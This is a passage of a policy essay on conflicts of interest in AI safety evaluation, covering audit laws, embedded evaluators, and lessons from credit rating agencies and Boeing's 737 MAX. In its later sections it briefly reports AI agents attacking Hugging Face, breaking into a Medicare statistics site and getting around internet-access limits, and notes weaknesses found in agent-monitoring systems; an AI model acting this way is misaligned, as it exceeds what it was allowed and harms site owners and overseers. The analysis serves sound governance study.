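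The developer has to look for a substitute before relying on the lack of one, as the National Academies do before declaring a conflict "unavoidable". The Code is better than the developers' frameworks here because somebody can check whether a public call took place and how long it lasted. Under the Code, the developer should also treat the missing evaluation as a reason for caution.

But the developer still runs the search and then makes the decision. Suppose it advertises for an evaluator, offers ten days with the model and insists on approving every sentence of the report. An organisation that follows AEF-1 would have to refuse, and the developer could report that it had found nobody. Lawyers would call this self-created necessity, because the developer caused the lack of substitutes that it then relies on. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, could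 ask what terms the developer had offered. Twenty business days is also a short time to recruit specialists and arrange secure access, particularly if several developers are looking for the same few people.

### New audit laws in the United States

American legislators have mostly turned to private auditors. Many of their bills use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for an expert body that a government licenses or approves to check AI systems. Developers and President Trump have also made voluntary promises.

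| Measure | Status | What it does | Can a developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Tells a state agency to set up a system for approving IVOs by 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| California AB 1405 | Signed the same day | Makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | The duty falls on auditors |
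| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five approved IVOs | Yes |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require an assessment every six months by a federally licensed IVO | Not if it passes |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | September 2026 | Promise outside evaluators access like an employee's | Yes |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Yes |

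Sources disagree about whether SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says it failed, but the legislative record shows that Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026 and that it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the same outcome, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

The confusion may come from how much the bill changed. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a state commission, and names Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, as the bill's source. AI Frontiers describes a version that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. The final law includes neither the commission nor that protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant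 evidence but does not settle the case. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

SB 813 has the most detailed conflict rules that these states have enacted. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but may not agree to make the payment depend on the result. It must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions. The state can withdraw an IVO's approval if a conflict impairs its independence. Each IVO must report changes in its funding every year. AB 1405 adds independence standards for auditors more generally, according to CIO Dive.

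A ban on payment by results prevents a developer from buying a favourable report outright, but an auditor may still be lenient to keep next year's contract. AI Frontiers objects that under most of these schemes the developer would choose its auditor as well as pay it, so a strict auditor could lose business to a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. SB 813 itself sets neither, though the state agency could add them to its criteria. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain from more auditing, which is a reason to check their case for audits against experience in other industries.

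Only Illinois now requires audits. Its law requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party", so the developer chooses its own auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The first audits are due in 2028, before California's deadline for auditors to register, so developers will be choosing auditors when the profession has barely begun to organise.

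The FRONTIER AI Act would go further by requiring the Department of Commerce to license the IVOs and the IVOs to report to federal overseers. Licensing would let the government remove an auditor that was too lenient. But officials can spot leniency only if they understand the systems well enough to see what the auditor missed. A state supervising a board of dentists faces the same difficulty.

### Promises from the developers

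In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators, who would work there with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, as Charnock and colleagues report.

METR had already tried this at Anthropic in March. One employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR thought some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that a tester inside a company can find things an outside tester would miss, although one person saw only part of one company's systems.

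Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators makes evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may also grow close to them, and in Thompson's account a closer relationship makes a conflict worse. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also work on site, but under laws that the company cannot revoke. To address part of the problem, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control, with the developer allowed to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. OpenAI's agreement with METR did not meet that standard.

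Since then, Anthropic has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to create a full evaluation practice. Accenture also earns money by helping its clients adopt Anthropic's models, so its stake is larger than METR's. Disputes over who may publish embedded evaluators' findings have already begun.

The White House accord followed on 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump planned to name somebody to oversee it. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that hires a weak auditor, or none, would break its promise without breaking the law.

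### Advising governments

Government advisers can have a direct financial stake in AI policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and received two conflict-of-interest waivers that year, one for each subject. The White House granted both under the test for ordinary federal employees, so it did not have to show that it needed Sacks in particular or had looked for anyone else.

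Sacks sold some of his holdings before the waivers. *The New York Times* later counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among the investments he had kept. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict and said the job had cost him money. The number of companies is a poor measure of how much he could gain, since many of the stakes may be tiny. But an adviser on national AI policy can affect hundreds of AI companies at once, which makes it harder to judge each stake separately. Others could also have done the job, since plenty of people understand AI policy without owning a portfolio of AI companies.

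The EU chose a stricter rule for its scientific panel, a group of up to 60 experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Under the AI Act, members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and must publicly declare their interests. This excludes the developers' own staff, who know the newest models best. The panel can partly make up for the lost knowledge by asking the Commission to demand information from a developer.

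California took a third approach in SB 813. The working groups that help set its standards for auditors must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things the state doesn't, and each has a reason to object to a standard that favours a competitor. But they have no such reason to object to a standard that every developer can easily meet, so the state will depend on the safety experts to do that, and some of them may own shares in a developer.

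## Why might conflicted experts be allowed to decide on AI safety?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of three leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, now want outsiders to test the most capable models before release. The Decoder reports that Amodei also wants a government agency that can block or withdraw a model. People now disagree mainly about how much of the decision to leave to those with a stake in it.

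In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis makes a detailed proposal for keeping the industry involved. He wants the United States to create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices Wall Street and is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. As Fortune (2026) explains, the leading developers would pay for the body and presumably have seats on its board too. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to a CNN report cited in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

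Others would leave more decisions about AI safety to the companies. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco as delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. They stand to gain from it, but they may still have good arguments.

### Knowledge inside the companies

Private companies hold much of the expertise and data needed to test advanced models, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues acknowledge in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* They add that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. Suppose a model fails to break into a practice computer network. It may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions. An engineer who built the test and has watched earlier models attempt it is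 well placed to tell the difference.

Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot easily write it down for others. Vermeule describes a similar argument for letting legislators draw their own electoral districts, which is that they know the local communities from experience and could not pass all of that knowledge to an independent commission. Vermeule also points out that people with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it. The best-informed decision-makers will therefore tend to have conflicts of interest.

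American courts do not usually treat an opinion that a judge forms during a case as bias. A judge who thinks very badly of the defendant by the end of a trial can still finish the case, because she formed that opinion by doing her job. As Judge Jerome Frank put it, "Impartiality is not gullibility." A safety researcher who has studied a model for a year may likewise have good reasons for her strong opinions. This argument does not answer objections to her financial interests, such as shares in the company that developed the model.

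An expert can also share her knowledge without making the decision. *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, an opinion column in the Financial Express, accepts that developers have considerable expertise and a commercial interest in seeming safe, and warns: "Don't assume that the first cancels out the second." The columnist would let companies correct errors, supply evidence and point out security risks, but would leave outside evaluators in control of the conclusions.

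One argument for letting conflicted experts decide is that a layperson may be unable to weigh contested evidence. If two engineers disagree about why a model failed a hacking test, an official who cannot follow the argument will probably side with the more confident or more senior one. That engineer then shapes the decision without ever having to answer for it. Adding more laypeople may not help if they all make the same mistake.

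This is a good reason not to rely on laypeople, but outsiders can be experts too. METR's three weeks inside Anthropic showed that an outsider with enough access can learn at least some of what insiders know. Governments also know more than developers about some dangers. An engineer at a developer may understand the model better than anyone but know little about biological weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that government institutes build the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because building it could require classified information.

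Outsiders can learn from insiders only if employers let their staff speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees, accusing them of breaking its rules on confidential information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said their dismissals were connected to their contacts with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell outsiders less. Protecting employees who talk to evaluators would do more to solve this than giving the company a vote, since its managers would cast it.

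### Too few experts without shares

Many experts on the most capable models own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues discuss this problem in their January 2026 proposal for outside audits, *Frontier AI Auditing*. Excluding every shareholder could leave too few qualified auditors, but including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts. Their general principle is that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess. In a footnote, they relax it:

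- The lead auditor should own no direct shares in the company under audit, and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Owning part of the company through an investment fund counts as an indirect holding.
- Other people who work on the audit should disclose any shares they own in the company, but may still take part.

Suppose four of an audit team's six members own shares in the developer. The four can stay and contribute their knowledge if they disclose their holdings, but one of the two members without shares must lead the audit and take responsibility for its scope, conclusions and report.

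Brundage and colleagues would treat recent employees similarly. If a long waiting period would exclude too many of them, they could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. The auditors would have to justify the exception and disclose it prominently.

Former employees of AI developers may find it hard to resolve a conflict of interest by selling their shares at short notice, because many developers are private companies. Selling should become easier if the companies list on a stock exchange, and the difficulty matters less for an audit that can be planned a year ahead.

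A more serious worry is that the lead auditor could simply sign whatever a shareholding subcontractor has written. Brundage and colleagues answer that this could happen under any conflict rules, and that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead auditor a reason to check the work, but she also needs to understand it. The rule therefore works only if the few experts without shares are good enough to lead.

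The rule also leaves a gap, because it bans direct shares only in the company under audit. An auditor who owned shares in OpenAI could apparently lead an audit of Anthropic, even though a harsh report might benefit her. At the least, she should have to disclose those shares.

AI auditing firms face a shortage of clients as well as experts. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees may threaten the firm's independence. A specialist firm with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and there are not many more than five frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that firms could reduce their dependence on each client by also working for other AI companies.

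These shortages may not last. Thurnherr and colleagues think that public and private bodies can build expertise over time if they have enough money. A shortage therefore justifies an exception for only one year at a time, and somebody should check each year whether the shortage still exists.

### Nobody is neutral

Even a well-staffed outside body would have interests of its own. Vermeule argues that some conflicts cannot be eliminated, only moved from one decision-maker to another. One of his examples is *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether it could overturn state courts' rulings on federal law. State officials feared that federal judges would use this power to extend their own authority. Justice Joseph Story replied that the final decision "must rest somewhere—wherever it may be vested it is susceptible of abuse." Taking the decision away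 from federal judges would have left state judges to rule on the limits of their own power.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron applies the same reasoning to any court that can strike down laws. Supporters of such courts say that a legislature should not judge the limits of its own power. Waldron answers that the court would then judge the limits of its own power, because "there will always be some person or institution whose decision is final."

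A neutral body is sometimes possible in theory, but politicians have little reason to create one or leave it alone. In 2011, Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of the state's independent districting commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. Hassabis's standards body could face similar pressure. Developers would pay for it, and Fortune cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president appoints, would supervise it.

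In *The Risks of Impartiality*, Vermeule (2013) calls impartiality "a good to be optimized, not maximized" and concludes that anyone designing an institution must compare the biases of all the available decision-makers. On this view, a critic who shows that developers have a conflict of interest must still show that someone else would decide better.

Besides economic growth, governments may want AI for their armed forces and for the votes that growth can bring. Newmoney reports that President Trump favours letting AI companies check themselves so that regulation does not slow the industry. A government whose voters fear AI could instead gain support by blocking a safe model.

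Rival companies gain or lose from safety rules too. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes how American developers are warning about risk while cheaper open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers, catch up with them. According to a Mozilla report from September, the best open-weight models were about four months behind. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the developers' views on safety are "very genuinely held" and that their businesses are vulnerable. A rule that restricted open-weight models could make the public safer and protect the developers' income, so their support for it is weak evidence either way.

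Critics of the industry have less money at stake, but they may have built careers and reputations on a position. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some outside evaluators have drawn attacks for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Such ties do not prove that an evaluator's tests are wrong, but someone who has warned about AI for twenty years might be embarrassed to declare a powerful model safe.

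The weakness in this argument is that some conflicts are worse than others, even when everyone has one. An executive might gain millions of dollars from a release, while an official usually earns the same salary whatever she decides. The Supreme Court relied on a similar difference in *Lavoie*, when it barred one justice but not his colleagues.

A developer generally gains if people believe its model is safe, while a prominent critic may gain if people believe it is dangerous. A balanced panel would need people with each kind of stake. If it had only the developer's engineers and officials who wanted rapid growth, its members would probably all lean towards release.

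Defenders of conflicted experts can reply that nobody knows how to weigh a critic's reputation against an engineer's shares, and that whoever ranks the stakes can influence who gets to decide. The Environmental Protection Agency's ban on advisers who held its grants shows that this danger is real. That is a good reason to avoid fine distinctions between stakes, but a company's executives clearly have more to gain from releasing its model than almost anyone else.

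Story and Waldron show that somebody with an interest will have the last word, but they give no reason why it should be the developer. Vermeule's comparison could favour a developer if the alternative were a government that wanted the model for a war, but somebody would have to make that comparison case by case.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Developers can act faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Brundage and colleagues also worry about speed, because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks of publication.

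The US Constitution's framers accepted a conflict of interest partly because it allowed faster decisions. Edmund Randolph objected to letting the president pardon traitors, because the traitors might be working for him. Alexander Hamilton defended the power because a quick pardon could end a rebellion before the legislature had time to meet. "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal," he wrote. James Wilson added that Congress could still impeach a president who was guilty himself.

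Most decisions about AI safety are less urgent than a rebellion. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each part of a developer's work on a schedule based on how quickly that part changes. The last column of this table applies their schedule to the question of who must decide.

| What changes | Proposed review | Must an insider be able to act first? |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture and security | Periodically, such as once or twice a year | No |
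| Training runs, releases and serious incidents | After major events and decisions | Only in an incident |
| The behaviour and settings of a model in use | Continuous automated monitoring | Yes, to stop or repair the model |

In July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no committee could have met quickly enough to stop them. Somebody with direct control of the computers had to be able to stop them. The same is true if a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people are using, because those people are exposed until someone repairs it. Outsiders can review the repair afterwards.

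A new release can usually wait. Hassabis proposes that developers at first voluntarily share their models with the standards body up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The head of a leading developer evidently considers a delay of several weeks tolerable. Waiting is harmful if, for example, the new model could help defenders find software flaws before criminals do. But the developer could give those defenders early access while it waited for permission to release the model to everyone.

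Governments sometimes act quickly. Axios reports that fears about cyberattacks pushed American officials into improvising regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Improvised rules may be poor, which is a reason to agree on a procedure before the next emergency.

Thurnherr and colleagues give speed a narrower role. If a danger is close and nobody has an adequate test for it, they would let whoever can develop one fastest do so. A developer could therefore build the first test of a new danger without also deciding what result is good enough for release.

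### Who cares most about the outcome?

People with a stake in a decision may also work harder to get it right. Story made this argument for letting each house of Congress judge its own members' qualifications, writing that "no other body, but itself, can have the same motives" to protect its rights and character. Vermeule calls this benefit institutional energy. A disaster could put an AI developer out of business, so its staff may look for dangers that an inspector with a checklist would miss.

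Developers may have a motive to watch one another too. The Live Science opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that one company's accident could damage the whole industry, as happened with nuclear power. American public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at every company's plants. But the institute worked alongside outside regulators.

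A developer's motive to avoid harm may be too weak to rely on, because the developer may not pay for most of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a 1% chance of bankrupting a company worth $100 billion and causing $500 billion of damage to everyone else. The owners' expected loss is $1 billion and the public's is $5 billion. If a delay would remove the risk but cost the company $2 billion, the owners would do better to release the model, although waiting would be better for society as a whole.

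Mutual policing can also break down when it matters most. Vermeule gives the example of small tennis tournaments, where each player decides whether balls on her own side are in or out. Players have a reason to call fairly because their opponents can retaliate, but self-serving calls become more common near the end of the match. Companies might similarly check one another fairly during ordinary releases, then stop cooperating once one of them thought it could win a decisive lead.

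One argument for letting AI developers decide on safety is that they have sometimes paused work at their own expense, so their concern for safety can outweigh their interest in revenue. This supports letting them be more cautious than the rules require, but not less cautious, because outsiders cannot know in advance when their interest in revenue will be stronger.

### A vote or only a voice?

Of these arguments, only the need for speed justifies letting insiders decide alone, and only in emergencies, when they may need to stop or repair a system. Insiders' knowledge is usually a reason to let them explain the evidence fully and correct mistakes, but not to give them a vote. It would justify a vote only if no available outsider could follow their explanation, which is less likely when evaluators have good access to the system.

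If there are too few competent outsiders to fill a panel, some insiders may need votes until more outsiders are available. Under the auditing proposal, shareholders would do part of the audit, but someone without direct shares in the company would still be responsible for its conclusion.

The lack of a neutral body is a reason not to let any one interested party decide alone, whether a company, a government or a group of critics. It does not give developers a stronger claim to decide than anyone else.

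A developer that refuses to release its own model usually gives up money, so its conflict of interest is little reason to distrust the refusal. A decision to release is more suspect because it may earn the developer billions. A developer should therefore always be able to block the release of its own model, but it should not have the same power over a rival's, because blocking that model could win it customers.

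## Why might conflicted experts be barred from deciding on AI safety?

A rule that bars developers' experts from deciding would still let them explain the evidence, so its supporters don't need to show that outsiders know as much as insiders. Supporters must still answer the complaint that too few outsiders know enough to decide, and part of their answer is that the developers helped cause the shortage.

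### A shortage of the developers' own making

AI developers employ many of the specialists, control access to their models and use confidentiality rules to limit what employees can tell outsiders. A developer that then claims only it is qualified to judge its model is relying on a necessity it created. Critics can argue that a company should not gain the power to decide because of a shortage of qualified outsiders that it caused.

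Courts reasoned similarly when they refused to reward Tapia-Ortiz and Ignacio for suing every judge. But a developer hires engineers to build its products, not to get rid of independent reviewers.

Defenders of the developers add that the shortage of experts without conflicts is real, whatever its cause. If somebody has to assess a model this month, blaming its developer for the shortage will not help find an assessor. A mistake by an unqualified panel could also harm the public more than it harms the developer.

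This reply is convincing about hiring, but much less so about access and confidentiality, which a developer could change by signing a document. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people could competently judge a model. Seventy work for its developer or a rival, 20 work elsewhere but cannot get access to the model, and ten are former employees who may not discuss what they learned. If the developer says that no qualified outsider is available, it can fairly blame the job market for the 70, but it could make the other 30 available itself. Its claim of necessity should therefore count only for the part of the shortage that it cannot end.

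Some of the obstacles to outside testing are legal. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that several speakers at a workshop wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover tests of software security, and that legislators should extend them to tests for other problems, such as discrimination. Developers can promise not to sue such researchers, but they cannot change the law. Governments that complain about the shortage of outsiders are therefore partly responsible for it.

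### People who never chose the decider

People sometimes knowingly prefer a decision-maker who has a conflict of interest. Two merchants, for example, might ask a respected member of their own trade to settle a dispute. The law professor Nancy Welsh, in *What Is "(Im)partial Enough" in a World of Embedded Neutrals?*, sees little wrong with that. She worries about arbitrators and mediators who owe their role to one side, usually a company that needs them repeatedly, when the other side did not choose them and cannot effectively object.

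One of her examples is a corn farmer's dispute with a company that ran grain elevators. Their contract sent disputes to a trade association. According to the farmer, the company belonged to the association, paid it more than $26,000 a year and had a senior employee on its board. A federal appeals court held that even if all this was true, it did not establish bias.

Unlike the farmer, who had signed a contract, someone harmed by an AI system may never have dealt with its developer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency that runs the site had no part in OpenAI's test and could not have agreed to the risk. On Hobbes's account, people in that position have no obligation to trust a judge who gains if the other side wins.

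Defenders can reply that governments allow many risks without the individual consent of the people exposed to them, such as those who live near a chemical plant or under a flight path. A society that required everyone's consent would have no chemical plants or flights. Strangers can also benefit from an AI model, so a panel that blocks a model useful for medical research decides for patients who never chose the panel.

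The reply shows that requiring each person's consent is too strict. But people near a chemical plant usually have some collective say, because they can vote for the government that regulates it. A developer's executives do not answer to the public in this way, so the reply better supports letting public officials decide than letting the company decide.

Even that solution covers only one country's voters. Australians have no vote in the United States, where OpenAI trains its models. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed passengers flying from Indonesia and Ethiopia, on a type of aircraft that an American agency had certified.

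### Graders who worked for the seller

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), gave high grades to securities built from home loans, many of which later lost much of their value. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years examining why and reported its findings in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

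Before 1929, investors paid credit rating agencies for ratings. In 1970, according to the Senate subcommittee, the agencies began charging the companies that issued the securities instead. A bank that wanted a good rating for its product was now the agency's customer. By 2006, issuers were paying the agencies nearly $5 billion a year, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*.

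The subcommittee blamed the agencies' drive for market share and pressure from investment banks to inflate ratings. It also blamed inaccurate models and inadequate resources to rate securities and monitor them afterwards. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", as Rusch reports in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. Four commissioners dissented from the majority report.

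S&P denied helping to cause the crisis. In HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*, the company said that its downgrades in 2007 and 2008 reflected a collapse in credit quality but did not cause it. It regretted that, "like many others", it had not foreseen the housing downturn. This defence has some force, because a faulty model can push every rating in the same direction without anyone trying to please a client. But Banker & Tradesman's *Panel* reports that internal documents showed both agencies failing to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market, which ignorance does not explain.

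Regulators had made the conflict worse. Federal rules allowed some financial institutions to buy only securities with good ratings, so banks needed good ratings even if investors learned little from them. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later said that regulators had also been wrong to rely on top ratings. AI audits could create the same incentive. If a certificate helps a developer in court or helps it win government contracts, the developer will care more about getting the certificate than about learning what is wrong with its model.

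Congress considered radical reforms of the credit rating agencies but passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 without them, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Issuers went on paying for their ratings, so the conflict that investigators had described remained. The Senate subcommittee suggested that the SEC rank the agencies by accuracy, which would give them a reason to be strict.

Such a ranking would be much harder to produce for AI auditors. A rating agency rates thousands of securities, and investors eventually learn which borrowers defaulted. An AI auditor might assess a few models a year for dangers that rarely cause a disaster, so a careless auditor could keep a perfect record for a decade. The comparison with rating agencies therefore makes AI auditing look safer than it is, though it is too harsh on evaluators such as METR, which doesn't take fees from developers.

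### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, rather than a separate company like a rating agency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new aircraft meets safety rules before airlines may fly it, but it can authorise the manufacturer to do part of that work on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees served as the FAA's "authorised representatives" while Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

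These figures come from an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published as *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee began it after two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

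Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. The committee found several occasions on which Boeing's representatives did not tell the FAA something important that they knew.

| When | What Boeing's representatives knew | What they or Boeing did |
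|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing feared that calling MCAS a new function would bring more scrutiny and more pilot training | A representative approved describing it to outsiders as an addition to an older system |
| 2015–2018 | In a simulator, a test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, though federal guidelines assume four | Several representatives knew, and none told the FAA |
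| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, which had caused a test pilot trouble | One representative raised the problem, and Boeing made minor changes without telling the FAA |
| 2017 | An alert that should warn pilots when two sensors disagree did not work on most of the fleet | Boeing kept delivering the aircraft, and the representative did not tell the FAA |

The representative who questioned repeated activation in 2016 had the expertise to identify a central cause of both crashes, and he raised it more than two years before the first. But he reported to Boeing, and his colleagues decided that the problem broke no requirement. In a survey Boeing conducted that year, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

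The FAA used to authorise individual engineers to act for it, and they had regular contact with somebody at the agency. When it authorised Boeing as an organisation instead, Boeing's managers came between the engineers and the agency's specialists, which made it easier for the engineers to stay silent. A former Boeing engineer told *The Seattle Times* that under the old system people knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. Engineers worked in the same industry under both systems, so the difference suggests that the FAA can weaken the effect of a conflict by changing whom the expert answers to.

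Delegation also reduced the FAA's ability to judge Boeing's work. A technical review that the agency commissioned found that FAA engineers may have lacked the insight to assess the MAX because they had not been involved enough. An agency that lets a company check its own work because the company knows more will be even less able to check that work the next time. The same could happen to a government that relied on AI developers to assess their own models, and the resulting shortage of outside experts would then seem to justify relying on the developers again.

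Another official review was much more favorable to the FAA and Boeing. The transport secretary, Elaine Chao, had appointed a Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) found that they had followed the certification process, which it called effective, and warned against dismantling delegation. It also noted that the FAA had kept the task of approving the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before delegating it to Boeing. Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* quotes the report as calling delegation "an appropriate and effective tool".

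The two reviews had different aims. The special committee's job was not to find fault, and it described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". Democratic staff wrote the House report and had emails and whistleblowers to draw on. Their strongest answer to the special committee is that following the process was no defence, because an aircraft model that met the rules had crashed twice.

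The special committee also cited American aviation's safety record. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell from 80.9 in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. That is impressive, and manufacturers did much of the checking during those years. But the 2019 figure evidently leaves out the two MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. With roughly a billion passengers a year, the 346 deaths in those crashes would alone bring the rate to about 35.

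More recent evidence favours delegation, at least for routine checks. The FAA stopped Boeing from certifying individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and 787s in 2022. From September 2025, the agency and Boeing issued these certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months the two had produced comparable findings about production quality, and it let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates on 20 July 2026. Conflicted inspectors apparently did as well as neutral ones, though they knew that the FAA was comparing the two groups. The test also concerned whether each aircraft matched an approved design. It provides little evidence of whether Boeing would admit that a new design was dangerous, which is closer to the question an AI developer faces before a release.

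Like Boeing's representatives, a safety researcher at an AI developer is paid by the company whose product they assess. But Boeing's representatives worked to written standards on behalf of an agency that could refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas American AI developers need no such certificate. However, once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it cheaply, while very few people can test an airliner.

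A milder remedy than exclusion might also have helped in the Boeing case. The committee found that no specific rule had required the representatives to report the 10-second test result. A rule requiring them to report such results directly to the FAA might have prevented much of the harm, even if they had kept all their other tasks. It would have done less about the pressure they described, since an engineer who fears for her job can interpret a reporting rule narrowly.

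### What the developers did in 2026

Boeing's conduct in the 2010s does not prove that AI developers will behave the same way, and they now have their own record, some of it to their credit. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised.

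A company that cared only about revenue would probably not have shelved a finished product. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, when regulators and customers were watching and another incident could have harmed it more than a delay would. Both explanations fit the facts, but they lead to different predictions about what the company would do if nobody were watching.

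Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for the change, since a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the new condition makes a safety decision depend on the company's competitive position, which is the interest that critics fear will influence it. Anthropic could also make the change by itself, and the people the original pledge was meant to protect had no power to enforce it.

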